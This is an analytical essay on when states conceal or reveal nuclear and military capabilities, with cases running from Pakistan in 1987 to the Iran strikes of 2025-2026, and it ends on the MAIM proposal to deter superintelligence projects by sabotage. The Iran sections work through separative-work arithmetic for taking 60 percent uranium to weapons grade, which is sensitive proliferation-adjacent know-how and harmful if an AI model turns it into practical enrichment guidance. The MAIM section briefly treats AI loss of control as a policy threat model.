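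Scholars had mostly assumed that states would not reveal their clandestine military capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the article, Long explained that the choice depends on whether the state has other ways to achieve the same effect and how quickly the enemy could respond.

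| | Enemy can counter it quickly | Enemy needs a long time to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Keep it secret | Depends on the case |
| The state has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

The main example is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had no other warning of a major war that was as good, and it expected the Soviet Union to fix the problem easily if it found out. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union moved its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They now believed that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet submarines, even if it knew why it needed them.

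Long thinks disclosure is less useful in a crisis. The enemy may back down, fix the weakness that disclosure exposed and return to the dispute two years later, unless the disclosing state has secured a lasting political gain in the meantime. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

Green and Long's reasoning was not about nuclear programs, but it applies to them fairly well if the enemy's countermeasure is an air strike. Syria had good reason to keep its only reactor secret, because Israel could destroy it in a night. A state with duplicate plants or deep tunnels risks less by revealing its program. Finished weapons lower that risk the most, because an attacker would then risk nuclear retaliation.

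The simple survival model used earlier gives a rough threshold for when to reveal a site. If an attacker has a 0.3 chance of finding a secret site and always strikes what it finds, revealing the site makes it safer only if the chance of a strike afterward is below 0.3. The site's resistance to bombs does not affect this threshold, because it is the same in both cases. Hardening still matters indirectly, since an attacker is less likely to bomb a site it does not expect to destroy.

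### Pakistan's threat of January 1987

In late 1986, a few hundred miles from the Pakistani border, India began Brasstacks, the largest military exercise the subcontinent had seen. It involved 16 divisions, according to ADST (2017), which collects the recollections of American diplomats. Pakistan feared an invasion and mobilized its own army.

On 28 January 1987 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment program, spoke at his home with the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar. Khan said that Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and built the bomb, though Nayar had no other evidence of either. Khan added that Pakistan would use the bomb if India ever drove it "to the wall".

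*Nuclear Signaling in South Asia* (Chari 2013) reviews the many disputes about the interview. Nayar later said he had provoked Khan by inventing a story that India's top nuclear official had said Pakistan had neither the men nor the materials for a bomb. He also admitted copying most of the published text almost word for word from an article by Khan in a Pakistani newspaper.

Chari doubts that Khan could have met an Indian reporter without the army's permission. Many people in Islamabad thought the same at the time, according to Dawn. In 2013 an Indian newspaper alleged that General Aslam Beg, the army's second-in-command, had arranged the meeting to show off Pakistan's deterrent, and that Khan had then said far more than he was supposed to. The government made Khan call the interview "false and concocted" and forced the resignation of the Pakistani editor who had set it up. The government's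 reaction fits either an unauthorized boast or an authorized signal that went too far.

The interview probably had no effect on the crisis. London's *Observer* published it on 1 March, the day before India and Pakistan agreed to withdraw their troops from the border. An earlier study that Chari co-wrote concluded that Khan's message had not reached India in time to matter. Chari has since found evidence that Nayar went to the Indian embassy straight after the interview, so the Indian government probably knew about the threat within days. But tensions had already peaked on 23 January, and Indian officials ignored the message because they did not think Pakistan had a usable weapon.

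In *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Fair argues from American archives that India knew a great deal about Pakistan's nuclear progress, and that Brasstacks was therefore a nuclear crisis after all. If so, Pakistan's suspected capability may have deterred India before Khan said anything, in which case his interview explains even less of India's caution.

Pakistan's president, Mohammad Zia ul-Haq, was more careful. On 30 March he told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished but did not intend to. This let him claim the capability without admitting to a weapon, at a time when Pakistan depended on American tolerance. Chari and his co-authors conclude that Khan's interview made the program harder for the United States to ignore and led both Pakistan and India to speed up their nuclear work.

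### South Africa's plan for gradual disclosure

In July 1977 a Soviet satellite discovered a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and under international pressure South Africa covered the shafts with concrete and abandoned the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. The following year P. W. Botha, then defense minister, approved a strategy with three phases:

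1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If it faced a serious military threat, it would secretly tell Western governments, above all the United States, that it had them.
3. If those governments still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground.

South Africa's plan was unusual because it was aimed mainly at Western governments rather than the expected attacker. South African officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that using the bombs would have been close to suicide. They hoped the prospect of a nuclear war would bring Western governments to South Africa's aid against Soviet-backed forces in the region.

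South Africa never went beyond the first phase. According to NTI, the threat receded when Cuban troops left Angola and Namibia became independent. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six.

Nobody can therefore say whether the plan would have worked. In 1977, signs of a South African bomb led other governments to press the country to stop rather than offer it protection, which gives some reason to doubt the plan. But no invasion was under way then, and Western governments might have behaved differently if one had been.

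### Libya's renunciation in 2003

Libya approached Britain in March 2003, after settling a dispute about the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It then worked secretly with American and British experts for nine months, according to Prime Minister Tony Blair's statement, which the Acronym Institute reproduces. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also agreed to keep only missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometers, according to Hart and Kile's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* reports that Libya promised to admit inspectors and describe its dealings with the nuclear black market.

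American and British officials disagreed about why Libya had done this. The Arms Control Association collected their explanations:

- John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had warned in April 2003 that Iraq's fate showed how costly the pursuit of such weapons could be for Libya.
- A State Department spokesman said that the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003 might have influenced the decision.
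- A senior American intelligence official replied that the seizure had not prompted it, because the talks were already well under way.
- Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, gave the credit to diplomacy and to Libya's wish to end its isolation.

The seizure cannot explain why Libya opened the talks seven months earlier, but it may have made Libya more forthcoming, because it showed that centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya during the talks. Fear of an attack fits the timing better, since Libya approached Britain in the same month that the United States invaded Iraq. But Libya had been trying to end its isolation for years, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, needed Western investment. Fear and economic need probably both played a part, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

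Libya's deal improved its relations with the West, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. His centrifuge program had been so far from producing a bomb that keeping it might not have saved him.

### North Korea's centrifuge halls

For years North Korea told visitors that it did not enrich uranium. In 2009 it reversed itself, and that September it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. On 12 November 2010 it took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to a renovated building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hecker had expected to see a couple of dozen centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Instead, he looked down on what the chief engineer said were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, as he describes in *A Return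 Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010).

The hosts hurried the visitors through the building, allowed no photographs and refused to give the machines' dimensions. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running. The engineer said the plant made fuel for a small power reactor under construction nearby and performed 8,000 separative work units a year, or four per machine. Hecker calculated that the same machines, if rearranged, could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

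North Korea was probably also hiding another plant. Hecker did not believe his hosts' claim that they had built this one in about 19 months. In *What I Found in North Korea* (2010), he argues that the centrifuges had probably run somewhere else first, and that a second, covert plant for bomb material very likely existed. Foreign analysts had missed even the plant at Yongbyon, which stood in the middle of a complex they had studied for years.

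Hecker saw the visit as part of a plan to improve North Korea's negotiating position. By tying the centrifuges to a power reactor, the government gave itself a civilian reason to keep them in any future deal. The government also needed a witness. A Foreign Ministry official reminded Hecker that North Korea had announced its enrichment plans in 2009, but "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker." This supports Green and Long's point that claims without proof tend to fail.

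The choice of Hecker as the witness may have been less planned. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, had heard about the plant at Yongbyon earlier that month. Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him, and he seems to have urged them to show it to Hecker.

North Korea ran little risk of attack by showing the plant. It had already tested two nuclear devices, and Hecker estimated that it had enough plutonium for four to eight weapons. He considered military action against it "out of the question", so the absence of a strike does not show that the visit deterred one. The disclosure had mixed results as a bargaining move. In *North Korea in 2011*, Hecker and Carlin judged that North Korea's nuclear advances had strengthened its hand, but that the United States and South Korea felt deceived by the secret program and were reluctant to negotiate.

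On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, in a hall full of centrifuges. Carlin and Hecker, who were both on the 2010 visit, conclude in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that this was a different hall from the one they saw then, with somewhat different machines. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) points to fast-acting valves in the photographs that isolate a failing centrifuge before it damages others. Such valves are hard to buy or make, so the photographs were fairly good evidence of technical progress.

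North Korea did not say where the hall was. Analysts cited in NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) placed it at Kangson, near the capital, partly because satellite images showed recent construction there. Others disagree, and Carlin and Hecker say only that it was almost certainly outside Yongbyon. North Korea thus did roughly what Holmes recommends, displaying the capability but withholding its location, the detail an attacker would need most.

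Carlin and Hecker believe that Kim was preparing his own population for higher tensions and wanted the United States to think he had more than enough short-range nuclear weapons to keep it out of a war in Korea. They estimate that the hall might raise production of highly enriched uranium by about 25 percent, well short of the "exponential" growth Kim had called for.

Satellite images published by CSIS show that North Korea kept expanding its program afterward, starting another building at Yongbyon in December 2024. The IAEA compared the building to the plant at Kangson. North Korea's weapons are probably the main thing protecting it from attack. Carlin and Hecker think it already had enough highly enriched uranium for about 50 weapons, though their estimate is very uncertain.

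### Iran's ten plants

A government can also announce a capability it does not have. On 29 November 2009, two days after the IAEA's board censured Iran over Fordow, Iran's cabinet announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear program, said they would be built far apart and "in the hearts of mountains" to protect them from attack (The Washington Times, 2009). Iran said the plants would make reactor fuel.

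President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran needed 500,000 centrifuges to fuel power stations producing a total of 20,000 megawatts. At the end of January 2010, Iran was using fewer than half of the roughly 8,600 at Natanz, according to the IAEA. Producing 20,000 megawatts would take about twenty large reactors, which would need at least 2 million separative work units a year. Each of the 500,000 centrifuges would have to supply four, about eight times what FAS estimated for Iran's existing model. MEMRI reports that Ahmadinejad said Iran would use a newer and more powerful centrifuge, but Iran was not yet producing one in anything like these numbers.

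Most outside experts therefore dismissed the plan. "They can't build those plants," Albright told the Associated Press in Dareini's *Iran May Be Planning Decoy Sites to Hide Military Enrichment Efforts*. Gary Sick, an Iran specialist at Columbia University, called it a "blustery" reply to the IAEA in The National's *Iran's nuclear announcement seen as chest-puffing bluster*. Aspenia Online's *Iran's latest enrichment threat* noted that the cabinet had made the decision, although the Supreme National Security Council normally handled major security questions. Iran's first vice president insisted the plan was not a bluff.

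Some observers thought that even an unrealistic plan could be useful to Iran. Albright worried that Iran might build decoy sites, and a former European diplomat told The National that the announcement could be cover for something already under way. One guess, in Arms Control Wonk (2009), was that other governments knew of further sites and had hinted that Iran should declare them, which would make the announcement another attempt to forestall exposure.

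A few months later Western officials warned that Iran was preparing to build more plants. FAS objected that the same plan could not be both an empty boast and a grave danger. The criticism is fair, but the episode also shows how a doubtful claim can help a state that fears attack, because a government considering a strike has to allow for sites that may not exist.

When the IAEA asked in December 2009 for details of the enrichment plants Iran had announced, Iran said it would provide them "if necessary". In January 2014 it told the agency that it had begun a preliminary search for five of the sites but had not "finalized" any, because better centrifuges had given it more time (IAEA). More than four years after the announcement, Iran was still enriching uranium only at Natanz and Fordow. The skeptics had been right about what Iran could do, though this does not prove that it never meant to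 build the plants. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, just before Israel attacked.

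## Iran, 2025–2026: the strikes and what was hidden afterwards

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment of uranium. President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In April 2021, days after an explosion knocked out centrifuges at Natanz, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it was the only state without nuclear weapons that produced uranium enriched to that level. It still said its program was peaceful, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not think it was building a bomb.

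### One step from weapons grade

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked in June 2025. Cook notes in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026) that material at that level is a short technical step from weapons grade.

The standard formula for separative work shows how short the step is. It gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the share of uranium-235 in it:

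V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work of enrichment is the total value of what leaves the cascades minus the value of what enters them. Suppose operators fed in all 440 kilograms and left 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste. They would get about 251 kilograms of 90 percent uranium and 189 kilograms of waste:

251 × V(0.9) + 189 × V(0.2) − 440 × V(0.6) ≈ 560 separative work units

The product would contain nine significant quantities, each requiring about 62 units of enrichment work. Producing one from natural uranium takes about 6,400 units by FAS's figures, so Iran had already done about 99 percent of the work.

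A plant of about 500 square meters could finish the enrichment. It could hold 1,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, which, at half a separative work unit a year each, would need about six and a half weeks for the first significant quantity and a little over a year for all nine. This assumes that the cascades are already running and suit the task. A bomb would still require converting the gas into metal and building the weapon around it.

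In June 2025 Iran had roughly 20,000 centrifuges, most of them at Natanz. Inspectors visited Natanz and Fordow regularly and measured what the plants produced, so they would probably have noticed any attempt to take the 60 percent uranium. They knew much less about centrifuge manufacturing, because Iran had stopped applying the 1997 protocol in February 2021 and the IAEA could no longer count the machines Iran was making. Iran could have been storing some of them elsewhere.

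On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

Iran had also responded to a board vote in November 2009 by announcing ten new enrichment plants, which it never built. The Isfahan plant was more than a plan, since Iran had agreed to show it to inspectors the next day. But Iranian officials indicated at the time that they had not yet installed its centrifuges.

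### Twelve days of bombing

Israel attacked more than a dozen locations across Iran on 13 June, hitting nuclear sites, military bases and residential areas, and killing several leading nuclear scientists. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground pilot plant and the electricity supply to the underground halls. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought the sudden loss of power had probably damaged the centrifuges there. Israel also bombed buildings at Isfahan where Iran converted uranium, but it had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow.

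In the early hours of 22 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest US bunker busters, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes, on Fordow and Natanz, while a US submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attack lasted about 25 minutes and caused no known casualties.

Twelve of the bombs fell on Fordow. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterward that the bombers had aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had tried to protect with concrete caps. At each shaft, the first bomb broke the cap and the next ones went down the shaft. Raas and Long had imagined a similar method for Natanz, but at Fordow the attackers could use openings that Iran had already made to supply the underground plant with air.

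Caine also said that specialists at a Pentagon agency had studied Fordow for more than 15 years. After the plant ceased to be secret in 2009, Iran relied on the mountain to protect it, which gave the United States time to plan an attack on that particular site.

American aircraft dropped no bunker busters on the tunnels at Isfahan, reportedly because Caine's planners thought the tunnels were too deep. Missiles struck buildings and tunnel entrances instead, which could trap whatever was inside the tunnels without destroying it.

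### Months or years

Officials began publishing damage estimates within hours.

| Who | When in 2025 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June, Washington time | Enrichment facilities "completely and totally obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked preliminary report | 24 June | Sites damaged but not destroyed; a delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild them |
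| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years, which could last if Iran gets no access to nuclear material |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 28 June | Enormous damage, but some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| Iranian officials | June | At first "quite superficial" damage, later serious and significant damage |

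Grossi and Ratcliffe could both be right, because Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could get a few cascades running, whereas Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding the plants that Iran had lost. The leaked report was an early draft, written when analysts had little more than satellite images and intercepted messages.

The Israeli estimate depends on whether Iran can still reach its 60 percent uranium, a condition the other estimates mostly leave unstated. If it can't, it has to repeat years of enrichment with plants it no longer has. If it can, it needs only a small plant for the last step, and losing the large halls at Natanz matters much less. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of 20,000 centrifuges would leave 1,000, enough for the six-and-a-half-week calculation above.

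All of the estimates were of how much longer Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, because American intelligence did not think it had a bomb project under way.

In autumn 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security found extensive damage at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan and only limited progress in restoring what Iran had lost, according to Gooya News' Persian-language report *یک سایت زیرزمینی بزرگ و مشکوک در حال ساخت در اصفهان* (2026). The leaked estimate of a few months therefore looks too short for the program as a whole, though it may still be right for a small secret plant, which satellites could easily miss.

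### A stockpile nobody has counted

On the first day of the bombing, Iran told the IAEA that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, but did not say what they were. Inspectors have not verified Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent since then.

In early July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. That September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Inspectors returned to some sites that had not been bombed, but Iran never let them into the bombed ones. In November, after another vote by the IAEA's board, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

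Even this limited access ended with the next war. On 14 September 2026, Grossi said inspectors had gone six months with virtually no access to any Iranian nuclear facility, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. This was an inference, since no inspector had been inside since the bombing, and the location of the rest was still unclear. The cylinders that normally hold the material are small enough to move by truck, so Iran could have divided it among several places.

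The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 described even greater uncertainty about the Isfahan enrichment plant. According to Reuters, which saw the confidential text, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnel network, but one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. The plant is not an undeclared site in the usual sense, because Iran had reported it and outsiders know that it exists or was meant to.

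The agency said it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had neither let it inspect the plant nor shown it the design. Later in November, the United States and European governments urged Iran at an IAEA meeting to reopen the bombed sites to inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Iran says the war blocked the access routes (Radio Farda's *گروسی*). This is plausible for collapsed halls and buried tunnels, where inspectors would also face unexploded bombs. But it does not explain why Iran has withheld the design information, which it could send to the IAEA without reopening those routes.

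### Iran's charge against the inspectors

Iran has another reason for keeping inspectors out. Araghchi accused Grossi of directly facilitating both the board's 12 June 2025 vote and the attacks that followed. Other Iranian officials accused inspectors of spying and said the agency had passed sensitive information to Israel. Grossi rejected the accusations and pointed out that his agency had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

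The timing somewhat supports the political part of the charge, since Israel attacked the morning after the vote. But Israel had clearly prepared the operation long before and might well have attacked without the vote.

The attackers probably did not need inspectors to find their targets. American intelligence had located Natanz and Fordow before any inspector saw them, and both had been public knowledge for more than 15 years. But inspections could still have helped the attackers decide which halls mattered. Every few months the IAEA told its member governments, including Israel and the United States, how many cascades were running in each plant and how much uranium Iran had. Both countries could have used those reports to choose targets, whether or not anyone at the agency intended it.

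The attackers destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors had visited. They may or may not have hit the new Isfahan plant, which inspectors had never seen. Iran therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it is not trying to build a bomb, and that reason may hold no matter who was at fault.

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, three weeks into a new round of nuclear talks. Trump announced "major combat operations", and the opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials. The war's aims went well beyond the nuclear program, but the attackers also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Cook lists Natanz among the targets.

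Khamenei's death may matter more to the nuclear question than the new damage. American intelligence had assessed that he suspended Iran's weapons program in 2003 and had not approved a new one. He had also publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. His successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, leads a country that has been bombed twice during negotiations, and outsiders know little about his views on nuclear weapons.

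The two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June they signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. According to *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026), Grossi said inspectors would return to the enrichment sites under the memorandum. Fighting resumed on 8 July, before the inspectors had returned. *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump held off on ordering further strikes at the beginning of August after talking with allies in the Gulf.

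After the American midterm elections in November, Trump was considering new strikes, continued economic pressure or a deal with significant concessions to Iran, according to *Trump meets with national security team, says Iran war decision coming "soon"* (Ravid, 2026). Qatari mediators had drafted a two-day exchange. On the first day, the United States would lift the blockade and release some of Iran's frozen funds, and Iran would invite inspectors to the bombed sites on the basis of the Cairo agreement. On the second day, the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed, would reopen. Talks would then turn to the highly enriched uranium.

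By early December neither side had carried out the exchange. The two countries were still trading strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and their talks had stalled (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). PressTV's *Araghchi* (2026) reports that Araghchi said Iran was ready for either diplomacy or renewed confrontation.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The mountain that American analysts call Pickaxe stands a little over a mile from Natanz. Its tunnels date from before the wars. In 2020, an explosion that Iran called sabotage wrecked a centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz. In response, Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains.

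The site lies up to 100 meters deep in granite, and Cook reports that analysts doubt that even the largest American bunker busters could destroy it. The United States did not bomb it in June 2025. Since then Iran has fenced the area and reinforced several tunnel entrances. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year.

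Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place at Pickaxe Mountain. The IAEA cannot check because Iran has barred it from the site. On 26 November Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there, but he also said that "if we do something, we will definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain".

Trump's first remark seems to contradict the satellite images, but he may have meant that nobody had seen signs of enrichment. Construction could also have slowed after September. Satellite images can show trucks, fences and concrete, but not whether a hall contains centrifuges or machine tools, or is empty. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain remains a top nuclear concern amid Trump's threat* also questions whether the site is operating and whether bombing it would achieve its purpose.

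A workshop for assembling centrifuges would contain no uranium, so bombing it would not reduce Iran's stockpile. But the tunnels could also house an enrichment plant. If Iran is still building the site, an early strike might stop it from finishing, but the attacker would have very little evidence of the site's purpose. American agencies faced the same choice at Fordow before 2009 and decided to wait.

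### Behjatabad

In November 2026 Ben-Tzion Macales, a researcher in Israel, noticed another large excavation on satellite images, near Behjatabad and about 62 kilometers from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear site. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first visible work to December 2025, while *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) dates it to January 2026. On either date, Iran started digging after the first war and continued through the second.

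Lair counts five tunnel entrances. He estimates from a digital terrain map that the tunnels could run about 150 meters below the surface if they go straight into the mountain, and 200 meters or more if they turn toward its center. Nobody outside Iran knows which route they take. Estimates of Fordow's depth are 80 to 100 meters. Iran also appears to be fencing nearly 50 square kilometers, though the underground part must be far smaller.

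Lair thinks the site is probably a missile base for the Revolutionary Guard, because its location and entrances resemble those of other missile bases. He expects such a base would eventually need garages and buildings for checking missiles, and says he would reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. The Institute for Science and International Security also considers missiles a possible use, but says that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out", citing the heavy security, the unusual speed of construction and Iran's history of underground building.

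Lair has the better argument so far. One would expect security and speed at any military site in a country at war, and Iran has many more missile bases than enrichment plants. The location midway between two nuclear sites is weak evidence, because central Iran contains much else. Neither analyst has reported a nuclear signature such as uranium particles or purchases of centrifuge parts.

The images are detailed enough that Lair could tell from the color of the excavated rock that Iran had started tunnels on the western side of the mountain, hit different ground and given up. Outsiders could follow the digging almost day by day without knowing what it was for.

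### Did force work?

Supporters of the strikes can point to large, visible results. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent in June 2025, and there is no public evidence that it has enriched any since. It lost its known enrichment plants, important conversion facilities and some of its most experienced scientists. Eighteen months later, it has not tested or announced a bomb.

The attackers have also shown that they will strike again, so Iran can expect to lose Natanz if it rebuilds the site in the open. That prospect may discourage Iran more than the damage itself does, and it could make the delay much longer than the Pentagon's estimate of one or two years.

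Critics reply that the United States and Israel replaced a program that inspectors monitored with one that nobody can monitor properly. In June 2025 inspectors could say how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had and where most of it was, but now they can do neither. Iran may also have more centrifuges than the attackers destroyed, and it is building at sites at least as hard to bomb as Fordow. The absence of known enrichment is less reassuring than it sounds, because the inspectors who would have detected it have gone.

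Historians have made similar arguments about Osirak. After that strike, Iraq's nuclear work grew at sites that inspectors did not visit. But Iran, unlike Iraq then, has a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium outside safeguards, so it needs far less time, space and electricity to finish enriching uranium for a weapon.

The critics exaggerate the change. Inspectors already knew little about Iran's centrifuge production before the war, and Iran might have restricted them further even without an attack. The program is also still partly watched. Satellites cover the known tunnel entrances, and Israel's killing of so many scientists in June 2025 suggests that it had excellent human sources or intercepts. But such intelligence is better for detecting a truck or a conversation than for confirming that all the cylinders are still in a tunnel.

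Whether the strikes reduced the risk of an Iranian bomb depends on both the damage they did and whether they made Iran more likely to try to build one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the war there was a 5 percent chance each year that Iran would try, and a 20 percent chance that an attempt would succeed before someone stopped it. The yearly risk was then 1 percent. If the strikes doubled the chance of an attempt to 10 percent, they reduced the overall risk only if they also cut the chance of success to less than 10 percent.

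The destroyed plants and the threat of another attack lower Iran's chance of building a bomb, while the absence of inspectors and the deeper tunnels raise it. The strikes have probably made an open race to a bomb much harder, because Iran would have to rebuild large plants under constant observation. But they have also made a small, secret effort harder to detect, and with 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a small effort could be enough. The second war also counts against the strongest claims that the first strikes succeeded, because the United States and Israel would have had less reason to bomb nuclear facilities again eight months later if they had been confident that the program was over.

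### The evidence that would decide it

Better satellite images are unlikely to settle the dispute. The most important evidence is underground or in Iranian files.

| Evidence | Would support the claim that force worked | Would support the claim that the program went out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 percent uranium | All of it buried, damaged or still in its original cylinders | Some of it missing or enriched further |
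| The Isfahan plant | An empty or ruined hall | Working centrifuges, or signs that Iran had removed them |
| Centrifuge production records | Totals that match the wreckage | Hundreds of machines unaccounted for |
| Samples from Pickaxe Mountain | No uranium particles | Particles of highly enriched uranium |
| Leadership records since June 2025 | No order to build a weapon | An order to build one, especially if it cites the strikes |

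Checking the uranium first would be most informative, because Iran cannot quickly replace it and the IAEA has prewar records to compare it with. If inspectors found all 440 kilograms untouched, that would greatly strengthen the case that the strikes gained time. If a tenth were missing, the extensive damage elsewhere would be little reassurance, because that amount is about enough for one bomb.

Centrifuges would be harder to account for. Inspectors never had a full count of the machines Iran made after February 2021, and thousands may now lie crushed in collapsed halls. As with Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, even an honest declaration might not account for everything, and the missing centrifuges could be enough to equip a small enrichment plant.

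Leadership records would help with the question of motive, but like Iran's weapons archive, they may not come out for many years.

The Qatari proposal would let inspectors begin with the bombed sites, which include the Isfahan tunnels. As Ravid describes it, they would not be invited to Pickaxe Mountain or Behjatabad. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran would not negotiate until the United States met seven conditions.

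## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

In March 2025, three months before American bombers attacked Fordow, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another's most ambitious AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

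In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called in *Time* for an international halt to frontier AI development, with countries willing to bomb a data center that violated it. David Abecassis recalls this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Yudkowsky wanted the threat to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM could begin without one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected powerful states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone endorsed the idea. They proposed measures to make such sabotage less likely to lead to war.

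### Why a rival's project would threaten other states

A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that such a state might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, because nobody could enforce them afterward. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

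The fastest route to such a lead would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country a few months ahead when the recursion began might soon be far ahead.

Critics doubt the lead would be so large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. They also think nuclear powers could protect their forces well enough to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery would have to go through testing and manufacturing.

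In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so neither side can show how fast it would go. But rivals may act on fear alone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that even unjustified worries about a disarming strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. The prediction that states will consider sabotage could therefore hold even if superintelligence is less powerful than MAIM's supporters believe.

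### From espionage to missile strikes

The proposal arranges a state's possible responses in an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building
2. Covert sabotage, which slows the project without revealing who is responsible
3. Overt cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centers
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it needs to go further.

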